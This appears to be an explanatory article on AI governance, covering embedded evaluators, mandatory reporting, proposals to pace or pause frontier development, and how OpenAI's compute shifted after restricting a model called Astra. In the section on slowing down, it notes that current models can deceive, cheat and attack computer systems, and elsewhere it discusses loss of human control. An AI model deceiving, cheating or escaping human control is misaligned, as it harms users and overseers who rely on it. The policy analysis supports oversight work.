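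Evaluators inside a company could detect a powerful unreleased model, a neglected review process or, with luck, a secret training project. They would be much less likely to notice a customer using a released model for surveillance. Their value to the public also depends on what they are allowed to publish, as METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic showed. If they could not publish their findings, or at least warn a regulator, their work would mainly inform the company.

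Mandatory reporting could cover companies that refuse to admit evaluators. OpenAI wants itself and other companies to be required to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Sarma and colleagues list figures that laboratories do not systematically report, including the share of their research that is automated, how much compute goes to AI-directed experiments, and how much of the improvement in models comes from AI-generated ideas. The last figure would be the best indicator of how much people still direct the research, and probably the hardest to measure.

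Reports alone cannot keep a dangerous model out of use. According to The Decoder, Amodei earlier called for compulsory outside testing of models for risks involving cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. A government agency could then block or withdraw an unacceptably dangerous model, as the US Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe aircraft.

These safeguards have support from people who disagree about whether to slow AI development. In Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball backs embedded evaluators, incident reports, strong cybersecurity and audits of safety practices. He also supports laws to keep people in practical control of AI development.

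### Arguments over slowing down

Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous agents. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computer systems, so researchers can study these problems directly. He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. He uses "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make models safe and having outsiders confirm that they are. He doesn't want to halt training, and in his November essay he called a full stop infeasible and undesirable.

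Anthropic wants the world to have the option of a pause as well. Favaro and Clark expect the company would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. They set several conditions for a meaningful pause:

- Well-resourced laboratories in several countries agree to stop under the same conditions.
- Each can verify that the others have stopped.
- The agreement specifies what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides.

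Favaro and Clark distinguish verification from detection, which is a lower standard. A country might detect a suspicious data centre from its electricity use without being able to show that it was training a forbidden model. They cite the treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles as proof that verification can work, but say such systems took decades to build. A pause by one company could begin immediately, though it would mostly change which company is in the lead.

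Ball objects to banning the use of AI to improve AI. He argues that a ban would delay advances in medicine and materials and harm economic growth and national security. He says it could also reduce safety, because every frontier company relies on increasingly capable AI to monitor agents, protect its systems and study alignment. He adds that the software flaws AI systems find already existed, and that hostile governments may already know about them.

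The last point is weaker than the others, because a flaw becomes more dangerous when thousands of people can easily find it. Ball's argument about safety research is harder to answer because, as he notes, research on alignment and on how models work can also make them more capable. If a rule restricted only capability research, someone would have to decide which projects count as capability research.

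Ball and Amodei both oppose handing AI development to AI systems with little practical human control. They disagree about rapid progress that people still direct. Amodei wants to pace it, while Ball wants to make it safer without a ban.

Governments have been less receptive than companies. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei's plan asks for China's cooperation while restricting its access to advanced chips, so China has reason to distrust it. Some readers suspected the proposal was marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock-market listing.

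### How OpenAI's compute moved

OpenAI's summer restrictions show one way a slowdown could fail. After the discovery on 20 July, OpenAI restored its training service with much stricter controls and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. On 7 August, preliminary evidence suggested that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, so the company required researchers to run it only in higher-security environments.

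In the following week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decline. These figures imply that Astra-class models had about a quarter of all the computing before the change. The table sets that total to 100.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 |
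| Total | 100 | 97.7 |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* calls this a measurement of what a safety restriction achieves inside a company that wanted it to work. That is a little unfair, because OpenAI wanted to secure Astra and did far less work on it. But a 2.3% drop in total compute is discouraging evidence about slowing AI development in general.

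The figures cover only one week of some reinforcement learning work. Most of the Astra computing between 20 July and 6 August went to testing safety and security improvements, so some of the later drop may have occurred because those tests had finished. Researchers may also learn less from experiments on older models, in which case progress slowed more than compute fell.

OpenAI concludes that debates about pace should also cover what happens to the compute that new controls free up. A company could reserve it for safety research, or a regulator could limit the total compute spent on capability research. Either measure would require reliable records of how the company divides its compute, which Chan and colleagues want companies to track.

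### Commitments since October

Amodei wrote in his November essay that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, so the company has started on the first step of his plan. OpenAI's chief executive promised in September to do the same, according to Outlook India. The White House accord with leading AI companies encourages similar steps across the industry, but the Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The United States has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

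The second step is harder, because competition law can prevent rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. In November he proposed five principles for legislation, which include risk assessments, audits and speed limits, but they are only an outline.

Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for capability research is more specific. The wait does not apply to safety research, an exemption that partly addresses Ball's objection and will test whether a company can keep the two kinds of research apart. The burden on Anthropic seems modest. If it trained such a model every two months, its capability researchers would go without the newest one about 23% of the time, and they could still use the previous one.
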